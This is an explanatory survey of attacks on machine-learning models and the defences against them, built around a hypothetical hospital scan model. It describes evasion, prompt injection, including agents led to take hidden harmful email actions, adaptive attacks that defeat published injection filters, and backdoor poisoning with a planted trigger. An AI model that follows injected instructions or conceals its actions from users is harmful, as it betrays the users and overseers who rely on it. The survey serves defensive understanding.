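# Adversarial and Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning as Research Areas for Securing AI Systems

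## What adversarial and privacy-preserving machine learning each protect

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on learned models and of defences against them. Privacy-preserving machine learning consists of methods for training or using models while limiting what anyone learns about the underlying data. Both fields exist because a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's rules. An attacker can therefore change a model's behaviour by altering its training data, and can sometimes infer information about that data by observing the model's outputs.

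In a hypothetical example, five hospitals want a model that estimates whether a chest scan shows a tumour. None has enough scans to train one alone, and none may share its patients' records with the others. They train the model jointly, then sell smaller clinics access to it as an online service.

### How a model learns

The hospitals' model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The formula takes a scan as a grid of pixel brightnesses, combines them through multiplication and addition, and outputs a prediction, such as 0.83, which a doctor reads as an 83% chance of a tumour.

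Training is the search for weights that give good predictions. The hospitals begin with scans that radiologists have already labelled. The training program runs each scan through the formula and measures how far the prediction lies from the label; this measure of error is the loss. For each weight it then works out a gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

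new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

With a weight of 0.50, a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The program does this for millions of weights and goes through the scans many times. Since every gradient depends on the scans used to compute it, the gradients carry some information about those scans.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. The hospitals might download a model that a company trained on millions of ordinary photographs, then continue training it on scans, which usually takes far less data than training a new model from scratch.

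The hospitals cannot pool their records, so they use federated learning. Each hospital computes changes to the model's weights on its own machines and sends only those changes, called model updates, to a coordinating server. The server combines the five updates and sends the new weights back for another round.

### The three things security protects

The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* lists three aims of information security. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access. For the scan service, confidentiality fails if a stranger can learn that a particular patient's scan was in the training set. Integrity fails if someone can make the model miss a tumour, and availability fails if the clinics cannot get an answer before the patient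 leaves.

The statute groups personal privacy and proprietary information under confidentiality. But the hospitals have two different kinds of secret, their patients' records and the weights of a model they paid to build, and a method that protects one may not protect the other.

### The NIST taxonomy of attacks

The vocabulary for attacks on models comes largely from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST (2019) published a first draft taxonomy in October 2019, and the March 2025 edition is numbered AI 100-2 E2025. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance, which NIST said it would update every year. More than 11,000 papers on the subject were posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, according to the taxonomy.

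*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines the field by attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems". Its glossary definition covers only the attacks, but its summary also includes the design of systems that withstand them, and this wider definition is the more useful one. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

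A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and calling a model "secure" means little without specifying one. Suppose a rival company wants a copy of the scan model, knows roughly what type of network the hospitals used, and can send the service 100,000 scans a month. A disgruntled radiologist, meanwhile, wants the model to produce wrong readings, knows nothing about the network, and can change the labels on 2% of one hospital's training scans. A cap on queries would slow the rival but would not stop the radiologist.

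The taxonomy classifies attackers' goals by the three aims of security, but uses "privacy" where a security engineer would write "confidentiality". Vassilev and colleagues explain that the field now uses "privacy" for both leaks of training data and theft of the model. For generative systems, which produce text or images, they add a fourth goal called misuse enablement, in which an attacker, who may well be a paying customer, gets around the restrictions a developer has put on a model's output.

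Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can only send queries, as any customer can. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to test how a system performs in the worst case. White-box attacks also include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence being tested.

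An attacker's capabilities are the parts of a system the attacker can control or access. For predictive systems, which classify or estimate as the scan model does, Vassilev and colleagues list control of the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use, and the source code, along with query access. Their sixth entry, the "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker, who can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels.

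The stage matters because it decides which of these powers are on offer. The main attacks on predictive systems line up as follows.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Stage | Aim it defeats | Typical power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the deployed model gets it wrong | Use | Integrity | Control of the input |
| Data poisoning | Tampers with training data to change what the model learns | Training | Integrity or availability | Control of some training data |
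| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger | Training, then use | Integrity | Control of training data and of later inputs |
| Model poisoning | Changes weights, or sends malicious updates in federated learning | Training | Integrity or availability | Control of the model or of an update |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that make the model slow and expensive to run | Use | Availability | Queries |
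| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | Use | Confidentiality of data | Queries |
| Model inversion and other reconstruction | Rebuilds features or content of the training data | Use | Confidentiality of data | Queries |
| Property inference | Learns a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of patients with some trait | Use | Confidentiality of data | Queries |
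| Model extraction | Copies the model's behaviour or parameters | Use | Confidentiality of the model | Queries |

Several of these attacks, including poisoning and model extraction, also work against generative systems, which have weaknesses of their own as well. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, receives its instructions and the material it works on in one stream of text, so it can treat text written by a stranger as an instruction. Many applications also connect the model to private documents or let it take actions, so an attacker can steal more data and do more damage.

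| Attack | What the attacker does | Aim it defeats | Typical power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Places text in material the model reads, so that the model treats it as an instruction | Integrity, availability or confidentiality | Control of a document or web page |
| Jailbreak | Words a request so as to get round restrictions on output | Restrictions on misuse | Queries |
| Training-data extraction | Recovers actual training text, images or records | Confidentiality of data | Queries |
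| Prompt extraction | Recovers the hidden instructions that an application's designer wrote | Confidentiality of the application | Queries |
| Fine-tuning circumvention | Trains the model further until it stops refusing | Restrictions on misuse | Control of the weights, or access to a fine-tuning service |

Three neighbouring subjects fall outside the field. The first is ordinary software flaws. If a thief guesses an administrator's password and downloads the hospitals' weights, Vassilev and colleagues leave that to existing taxonomies of cyberattack, whereas copying the model through its answers is model extraction. The second is accidental errors, such as a model misreading scans from a new brand of scanner, because no adversary is involved. The third is the use of AI to attack other systems, which NIST kept separate from securing AI systems in its draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025.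 These boundaries are not exact. The taxonomy counts reading a chip's electromagnetic emissions as a way to extract a model, but a hardware-security specialist could reasonably claim that attack for their field too.

### Input privacy and output privacy

Privacy-preserving machine learning protects data. Its main division is between input privacy and output privacy, which the United Nations (2023) distinguishes in a guide for statistical offices that compute on confidential records and publish the results. Input privacy lets several parties contribute data to a calculation without seeing one another's data, while output privacy keeps anyone from tracing the published results back to individuals.

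Secure computation protects the input data. It includes multiparty computation, in which the parties calculate a joint result by exchanging messages that do not expose their data, and homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on data that stays encrypted. Trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor, serve the same purpose, but the user has to trust the hardware maker or the cloud company running it.

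Differential privacy is an output-side protection that sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. In practice, it works by adding random noise. There are also older and looser output-side measures. *Privacy considerations for LLMs and other AI models* lists suppressing records, coarsening figures and releasing synthetic data.

Input-privacy and output-privacy techniques cannot replace each other. Ricciato (2023), of the European Union's statistical office Eurostat, describes input-privacy technologies as ways to compute the *exact* output that the parties agreed on beforehand. An exact output can still reveal private information. Suppose the five hospitals use multiparty computation to count their patients with a rare tumour, so that no hospital sees another's records. The total is 61 on Monday and 62 on Tuesday, after one new patient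 has joined the records and nothing else has changed. Anyone who knows that she joined can now infer her diagnosis, even though the cryptography worked perfectly. Adding noise to the published totals would blur the difference between the two days, but it would not protect the raw records from a server that collected them all to compute the totals.

In machine learning, the trained model is itself an output. In a blog series on federated learning, written with the UK government, NIST treats the participants' updates as the inputs and the finished model as the output, and warns that attackers have extracted training data from both. Federated learning alone therefore provides less privacy than it appears to. Even if the scans stay in the hospital, the updates it sends out and the model that is sold can reveal information about them. A later post in the series, *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving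 Federated Learning*, concludes that a complete system has to combine techniques that protect the inputs with techniques that protect the output.

### Where the two fields meet

The two fields overlap in protecting confidentiality. For example, adversarial machine learning studies membership inference as an attack and measures how often it succeeds, while privacy-preserving machine learning tries to guarantee a limit on its success. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic proof of security, and that people mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. Differential privacy is an exception because its definition implies an upper bound on the success of any membership inference attack.

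The overlap is narrower than the shared word "privacy" suggests, and it is ragged on both sides:

- Evasion, and most poisoning, attack integrity. Encrypting the hospitals' updates does not make a false label true.
- Model extraction counts as a privacy attack in the taxonomy, yet differential privacy gives no guarantee against it, because the method protects the training data and not the model.
- A server operator who reads the hospitals' updates is a central worry for input privacy. The taxonomy mostly leaves him aside, because its authors concentrate on what leaks from a model after deployment, however carefully the participants protected the training.

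What the fields chiefly share, then, is output privacy: leaks of training data from a finished model.

### Who could attack the hospitals' model

The example has a different cast of attackers at each stage.

- Before training, a contractor who labels scans can mislabel some of them on purpose. If the hospitals fine-tune a model from outside, its supplier can hide a backdoor in the weights before they ever download it, and researchers have shown that some backdoors survive fine-tuning.
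- During joint training, one dishonest hospital, or an intruder on its network, can send updates that steer the shared model. The operator of the coordinating server can follow every rule and still try to reconstruct scans from the updates. The hospitals are a smaller risk to one another in the same way, since each sees the shared weights after every round and knows its own contribution.
- Once the service is running, anyone who can alter a scan before it reaches the model can attempt evasion; a fraudster after an insurance payout would have a motive. An insurer with a customer account can try membership inference, to learn whether an applicant was ever a patient. A competitor can try to extract the model, and a vandal can send inputs that slow it to a crawl. The company that hosts the service could also look at the clinics' scans as they arrive, which is again a question of input privacy.
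- If the hospitals later add a language model that drafts a written report from the scan and the referral letter, whoever writes the letter can attempt prompt injection.

One party can hold several of these positions. A participating hospital is also likely to be a customer, so it could plant a backdoor during training and supply the trigger afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues observe that model extraction is often a step towards another attack. A competitor who can only query the model is a black-box attacker, but once he has recovered the weights, he can prepare altered scans on his own computer with white-box knowledge and no query limit.

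## Inputs crafted to mislead a model in use

In an evasion attack on the hospitals' service, the attacker takes a scan that the model classifies correctly and changes the brightness of its pixels too slightly for a radiologist to notice. The altered scan, called an adversarial example, switches the model's output from "tumour" to "no tumour".

The attacker can find the change with the same mathematics that the hospitals used for training. Where training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Writing x for the scan, y for its correct label and δ for the change, the attacker wants

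the δ that maximises loss(weights, x + δ, y), with the size of δ within a set limit

Without a limit on the size of the change, the attacker could substitute another patient's scan. Researchers mostly measure this size in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Digital images usually have brightness values from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value in the image by up to eight steps.

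### Why tiny changes add up

A model much simpler than the hospitals' shows how this can work. It multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, and adds the results to get a score. To reduce the score, the attacker subtracts 0.02 from every pixel with a positive weight and adds 0.02 to every pixel with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, so all 1,000 changes together lower it by 1.0.

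The score falls from 0.5 to −0.5. Under the usual conversion to a probability, the estimated chance of a tumour falls from 62% to 38%, although no pixel changed by more than about five brightness steps. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.03, because they mostly cancel out.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in deep image classifiers in 2013, the same year that Battista Biggio and colleagues published a paper on evasion attacks. Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that the cause was linearity. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by a small amount ε can change the score by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is tiny.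 They argued that deep networks are also vulnerable to this effect because engineers choose nearly linear components to make training easier.

Their argument led to a fast attack. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, then changes every pixel by the maximum amount allowed in whichever direction raises the loss. With a limit of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, the attack caused a simple classifier to mislabel handwritten digits 99.9% of the time. A change of just 0.007 per pixel changed a large network's label for a photograph.

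The attack works, but the explanation for it is in dispute. Many deep networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and behave linearly within each one. If the linear account were right, an image and its adversarial version should usually lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on trained networks and found that the two lie in different regions, and that the networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above still shows that a linear model with many inputs is vulnerable, but it does not establish why deep networks are.

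Szegedy and colleagues also found that one adversarial example often fools several models, even when they have different architectures or were trained on different subsets of the data. A fraudster who cannot see the hospitals' weights could therefore train a substitute model, alter a scan to fool it, and send that scan to the real service.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

The most successful practical defence is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of scans, the program first looks for the changes that hurt the current model most, then updates the weights to give the right labels on the altered scans. This makes training a min-max problem:

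choose the weights that minimise the average, over all training scans, of [the maximum of loss(weights, x + δ, y) over every permitted δ]

Goodfellow and colleagues used their one-step attack to approximate the inner maximum. Training this way reduced the error of the same kind of digit classifier on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained the network on random noise of the same size, and its error under attack stayed between 86% and 91%. Random noise almost never points in the worst direction, so a network can learn to handle it and remain almost as vulnerable to an attacker.

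A network that resists a one-step attack may still fail against a more thorough one. In a 2017 paper, Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out the min-max problem in its now standard form and used projected gradient descent for the inner part. This attack takes many small steps, bringing the change back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside.

Training against a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times the usual computation, because each weight update requires ten gradient calculations for the attack and one for the update itself. Faster methods reuse some of those calculations but are less reliable. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared ten-step training with one of these methods, FreeAT, on a small network. At a limit of 8/255, the network classified 47% of attacked images correctly after ten-step training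 and 40% after FreeAT. At 16/255, the figures were 22% and zero.

Adversarial training also makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports each model's accuracy on unaltered images and under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. In an early version from late 2020, an ordinary network scored 94.78% on unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.00% under attack. Madry's adversarially trained network scored 87.14% on unaltered images and 44.04% under attack.

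*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the scores of the most robust model on each test, except in the last column, which gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy relative to the ordinary models, across all the robust models on that test.

| Test | Permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered images, top model | Accuracy under attack, top model | Average accuracy lost, all models |
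|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The last column is approximate because about half of the comparisons use a related architecture, as nobody has published a score for the exact one. The leaderboard is also ageing, with its newest model dating from 2024, according to Bunzel. He ranks MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first.

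Defenses have improved since 2017, at least on this benchmark. But an attacker who stays within eight brightness steps can still defeat the best CIFAR-10 model on about a quarter of the images, and real attackers don't have to stay within that limit. For the hospitals, the loss of ordinary accuracy may matter more, because it would mean extra misread scans every day in return for protection against an attack that may never come. Bunzel makes the same point about businesses, which may accept a two-point loss as insurance but may find a model unusable after a ten-point loss.

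### Randomised smoothing and the certified radius

A model that withstands AutoAttack could still fail against an attack that nobody has tried. Certified robustness methods prove that no change within a stated size can alter the model's prediction. Some do this by tracing every possible change through the network layer by layer, but they require too much computation for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that applies to a model of any size or design. Earlier researchers had derived a weaker guarantee from the mathematics of differential privacy.

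In randomised smoothing, the service makes many copies of a scan, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve, and its standard deviation, σ, sets its strength. An adversarial change works by pointing in one precise direction, and much larger random changes tend to mask its effect.

The vote also yields a radius within which the answer cannot change:

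R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and pB is the probability for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28, and 0.1 becomes −1.28. Suppose that σ is 0.5, and that the model answers "tumour" on 90% of the noisy copies and "no tumour" on the other 10%. Then

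R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

and no change with an ℓ2 size below 0.64 can alter the result of the vote.

The proof considers the worst model that fits these figures. An attacker's change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction, and the only known fact about the model is that it answers "tumour" on 90% of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst such model has a flat boundary between the two answers, at right angles to the shift and 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. A shift of 0.3, or 0.6 standard deviations, leaves the boundary 0.68 standard deviations from the centre, so 75% of the copies still fall on the "tumour" side. At a shift of 0.64, the centre reaches the boundary and the vote is tied. Any smaller shift leaves the worst model's vote at "tumour", so the same is true of every other model that fits the figures. They also prove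 that nobody can certify a larger radius without further facts about the model.

In practice, pA and pB aren't known exactly, so the service estimates them from a sample of noisy copies and uses cautious bounds. The guarantee therefore holds with a chosen high probability, and every prediction requires many runs of the model.

Accuracy falls as the guarantee gets larger. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, using a model that was right on 67% of unaltered images. At a radius of 3.0 they certified 12%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%. A larger σ extends the radius but also obscures details the model needs to recognise the image. A change of ℓ2 size 1.0 could take one pixel from black to white, or move 1,000 pixels by eight steps each.

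### Whether a certificate amounts to security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates do not yet make a deployed model secure. Their main objection is that the radius measures the distance to the nearest input that would get a different answer, not whether the present answer is right. If a fraudster has already altered a scan and the model confidently answers "no tumour", the service can issue a certificate for that wrong answer. In their extreme example, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input with probability 0.75 is useless but earns a certificate everywhere.

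The objection is correct, but it doesn't invalidate the published results. Researchers compute certified accuracy on test images whose true labels they know, and count an image only if the model classifies it correctly. If the model classifies an unaltered scan correctly with a certified radius of 0.64, an attacker who stays within that radius cannot cause a misclassification. But a clinic receives scans without labels, and it cannot tell from the certificate whether a particular scan is correctly classified with a margin of safety or has been altered.

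Attackers can also choose changes that the certificate does not cover. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution contains about 150,000 colour values, so a change of ℓ2 size 0.64 spread evenly over them moves each value by less than half a brightness step. The RobustBench test for ImageNet allows changes of up to four steps per value, which can add up to an ℓ2 size of about 6. Rotating or shifting an image can produce a far larger ℓ2 change, though a person still sees the same picture.

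Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where adversarial examples cannot be, and can search elsewhere. They recommend showing the certificates only to people with trusted access to a model.

They discuss the obvious reply that partial protection is better than none and that certificates are still a research tool for specialists. They answer that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions, and they warn of "security theater". They argue for this prediction but do not measure how users behave. Their technical points are stronger. Together, these imply that a certificate is useful to someone who knows the limits on the attacker in advance, and the hospitals do not know what limits a fraudster will keep to.

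### Prompt injection

The hospitals' report-writing system has a different weakness. It is a language model, so it receives the designer's instructions, the doctor's request and the referral letter as one stream of text. A database program can accept a command and a patient's name through separate fields, and its code never treats the name as a command. A language model has only a learned tendency to follow some parts of the text as instructions and treat others as material to work with, and that tendency sometimes fails.

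Prompt injection exploits this failure. In the indirect form, the attacker writes a letter, an email or a web page and waits for someone else's model to read it, without ever using the system himself. That model is often part of an agent, a system with software tools for tasks such as sending messages and changing files.

In prompt injection, as in an adversarial example, an attacker controls part of the input and chooses it to produce a wrong output. But the attacker need not keep the change small. An attacker can put any text in a referral letter if nobody reads it closely, so prompt injection has no obvious equivalent to the certified radius that protects images.

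Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured this vulnerability through a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, participants had to make an assistant sorting a user's email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

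Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families.

Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which a real attacker usually cannot, so Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But real attackers can try again. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so even the 0.5% rate means about one success per 200 attempts, and the 8.5% rate about one per 12. Several of the authors work for companies whose models were tested, although the organisers hid the models' names from participants. All the models date from 2025, so the rates do not describe newer ones.

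### Why a defence has to face adaptive attacks

Suppose the hospitals buy a filter that blocks all 500 attacks on a published list. An attacker who knows about the filter will write a new one to get past it, and the results on the list don't show whether the filter would block it. An adaptive attack tests a defence with inputs designed to get past it, which the attacker may keep revising until they work.

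The early RobustBench list of defences for image classifiers includes some from two leading conferences that scored 0.28% and 0.26% under attack, barely better than no defence. Even AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses to test models, is a fixed set of attacks, and RobustBench restricts the kinds of model it accepts because some designs can defeat a standard test without being robust. Its scores are therefore best read as upper limits on robustness.

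In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that research on language models had largely stopped testing defences against attacks designed for them. Most papers used fixed collections of old attacks, or general-purpose automated attacks run with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with a method suited to it. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed an input, measured how well it worked and used the result to improve the next one. These attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning or a search in which a language model suggested variations. The researchers also held a competition for human attackers, with more than 500 participants.

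| Kind of defence | Attack success with adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, every case tested; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| A separate filter that flags suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, above 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
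| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, bypassed in every case |

Attacks succeeded far less often in fixed tests. MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of a standard set of old attacks. MELON, which runs the model a second time on a different task and compares its actions, failed to stop 76% of attacks by an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95% once the attacker knew the design. Secrecy therefore gave MELON some protection, but most attacks succeeded without any inside knowledge.

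On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. With images, by contrast, simple programs find adversarial examples far more effectively than people do. A language-model defence that survives every automated attack therefore still needs to be tested against human attackers.

The 96% success rate reported by Nasr and colleagues and the 0.5% to 8.5% in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues measure different things, although the competition included a model from the same SecAlign line as MetaSecAlign. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, including clumsy first tries, while Nasr and colleagues mostly count how often an attacker succeeded after being allowed to refine the attack. A defence can therefore stop more than nine in ten attempts and still fail against nearly every attacker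 who persists.

Nasr and colleagues did not test all 12 failed defences on the same benchmarks, so the percentages cannot be used to rank them. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, for filters, access to the filter's confidence score. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. A test of this kind can show that a defence is broken but not that it is secure, because someone may still find a better attack.

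### Restricting what the system may do

The results leave open the possibility of training a model to resist attacks. Nasr and colleagues observe that in research on images, training on a fixed set of attacks failed, while training that searched for new attacks at every step made models robust to the kinds of attack it searched for. The three trained defences in their study used examples generated by a mixture of fixed rules and optimisation, and all three failed. Searching for new attacks during training is harder for text, because the automated attacks are slow and less reliable than those for images.

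The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions it shouldn't, and to limit the damage. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) distinguishes among controls on the model (such as training against prompt injection), controls on the surrounding system (such as restrictions on data and tools), and human oversight (such as approval of consequential actions). It also mentions least privilege, the long-standing security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires.

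How well a restriction holds depends on what enforces it. NIST lists prompt engineering among the system-level controls, but an instruction in a prompt works only if the model follows it, and more than 95% of attacks succeeded against the prompt-based defences in the table above. Restrictions on tools, by contrast, are enforced by ordinary program code. If the hospitals' report-writing system has no means of sending email and can open only the current patient's file, no wording in a referral letter can make it send out another patient's records.

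Restrictions make a system less useful, since an assistant that cannot send email cannot reply to messages. An attacker can also still misuse whatever the system must be able to do. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work. For example, an assistant that sorts email needs permission to mark messages as read, and the attack on the contract deadline required only that permission.

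Human approval closes some of this gap, provided the person sees the action itself before it happens. Reading the agent's summary afterwards is a much weaker safeguard, because the attacks in the competition left no trace in the summaries. The full logs are often too long for anyone to check.

Defences trained into the model have measured failure rates, which are high under adaptive attack. The case for restrictions rests mainly on reasoning about what code can block, and in January 2026 NIST was still asking developers how mature each type of control was in research and in practice. For the hospitals, this reasoning is fairly strong for leaks but much weaker for the report itself, because a system that is allowed to write a draft can always write "no tumour" in it, and a doctor has to compare the draft with the scan to find out.

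## Tampering with the data a model learns from

Evasion and prompt injection target a model that is already in use, whereas poisoning happens during training. An attacker who wants to make the hospitals' model useless can flip labels at random, but the hospitals will probably notice because the model will do badly on the scans they set aside for testing. A fraudster targeting one patient can instead mislabel scans that resemble hers, so that the model misreads her scan and few others. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) calls such attacks "triggerless" because the attacker doesn't have to alter the patient's scan. Other attackers poison a model so that it leaks more about the rest of its training data.

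A backdoor gives the attacker more choice of targets. During training, the attacker plants a rule, such as "report no tumour whenever a small white square appears in the corner", and can later trigger it on any scan they can mark. Ordinary tests do not reveal the rule before it is used.

### How ten records make a backdoor

Suppose a model uses only two numbers for each scan. The number s is +1 if the scan shows a shadow and −1 if it doesn't, while m is 1 if there is a white square in the corner and 0 if there isn't. The model calculates

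score = a × s + b × m

and answers "tumour" when the score is above zero. Labels are +1 for a tumour and −1 for no tumour, and training looks for the weights a and b that give the smallest total squared difference between scores and labels.

The hospitals have 1,000 clean scans, none with a white square, and the presence or absence of a shadow matches the label in 950 of them. The best value of a is (950 − 50)/1,000 = 0.9, and the model is right 95% of the time. An attacker adds ten scans that show both a shadow and a white square, all labelled "no tumour". Because m is zero on every clean scan, b has no effect there, and training can set b to fit the ten new scans. The best weights are a = 0.9 and b = −1.9, so a scan with both a shadow and a white square scores 0.9 − 1.9 = −1, and the model outputs "no tumour".

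Unmarked scans get the same scores as before, and accuracy on them stays at 95%. Accuracy on ordinary scans would fall only if some of them happened to carry a similar square. If one in 500 did, and half of those patients had tumours, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.1 of a percentage point. Without the square, the same ten wrong labels would lower a only from 0.9 to 0.88, because they would contradict hundreds of correctly labelled scans.

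The number of poisoned scans the attacker needs depends on how training proceeds. If b starts at zero and the step size is 0.05, each poisoned scan moves b a tenth of the remaining way to −1.9. The first moves it to −0.19, the second to −0.36, and the seventh to −0.99, at which point the score of a marked scan drops below zero. The honest scans in between keep a near 0.9 but never move b, so seven poisoned scans are enough whether there are 1,000 honest scans or a million. The figure of seven doesn't apply to real models, because a deep network has no single weight for white squares. But honest data that lacks the trigger may fail to weaken a backdoor in a large model for much the same reason.

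### Web-scale data and shared model files

The attacker still has to get poisoned records into the training set. The hospitals know who supplied each scan, but a company training a language model may collect billions of web pages, too many for anyone to read.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to tamper with training data and examines their feasibility on ten popular datasets. Some datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the content separately, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change what later users download. Others rely on periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before a snapshot, leaving moderators too little time to reverse it before it is captured. At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack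 that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

An attacker can also poison training data by posting comments on other people's web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such comments would end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5% of those also passed the filters of one open dataset. Together, these rates imply that a planted comment would reach the dataset from about 0.13% of pages. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so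 their estimate doesn't account for server-side bot protection.

A dishonest supplier can also tamper with a shared model file in two ways. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in the file, which can run as soon as someone loads the model, from a backdoor in the weights. Malware scanners look for malicious code, but a backdoor adds none and only changes numbers among the millions or billions that make up the weights.

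### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic (which develops the Claude models), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science) published evidence against the view that larger models are harder to poison. Larger models had looked harder to attack because researchers usually described an attacker's power as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so the same share means more poisoned documents.

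Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so they trained the largest model on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

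The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model with the backdoor should therefore write gibberish after the trigger and sensible text otherwise.

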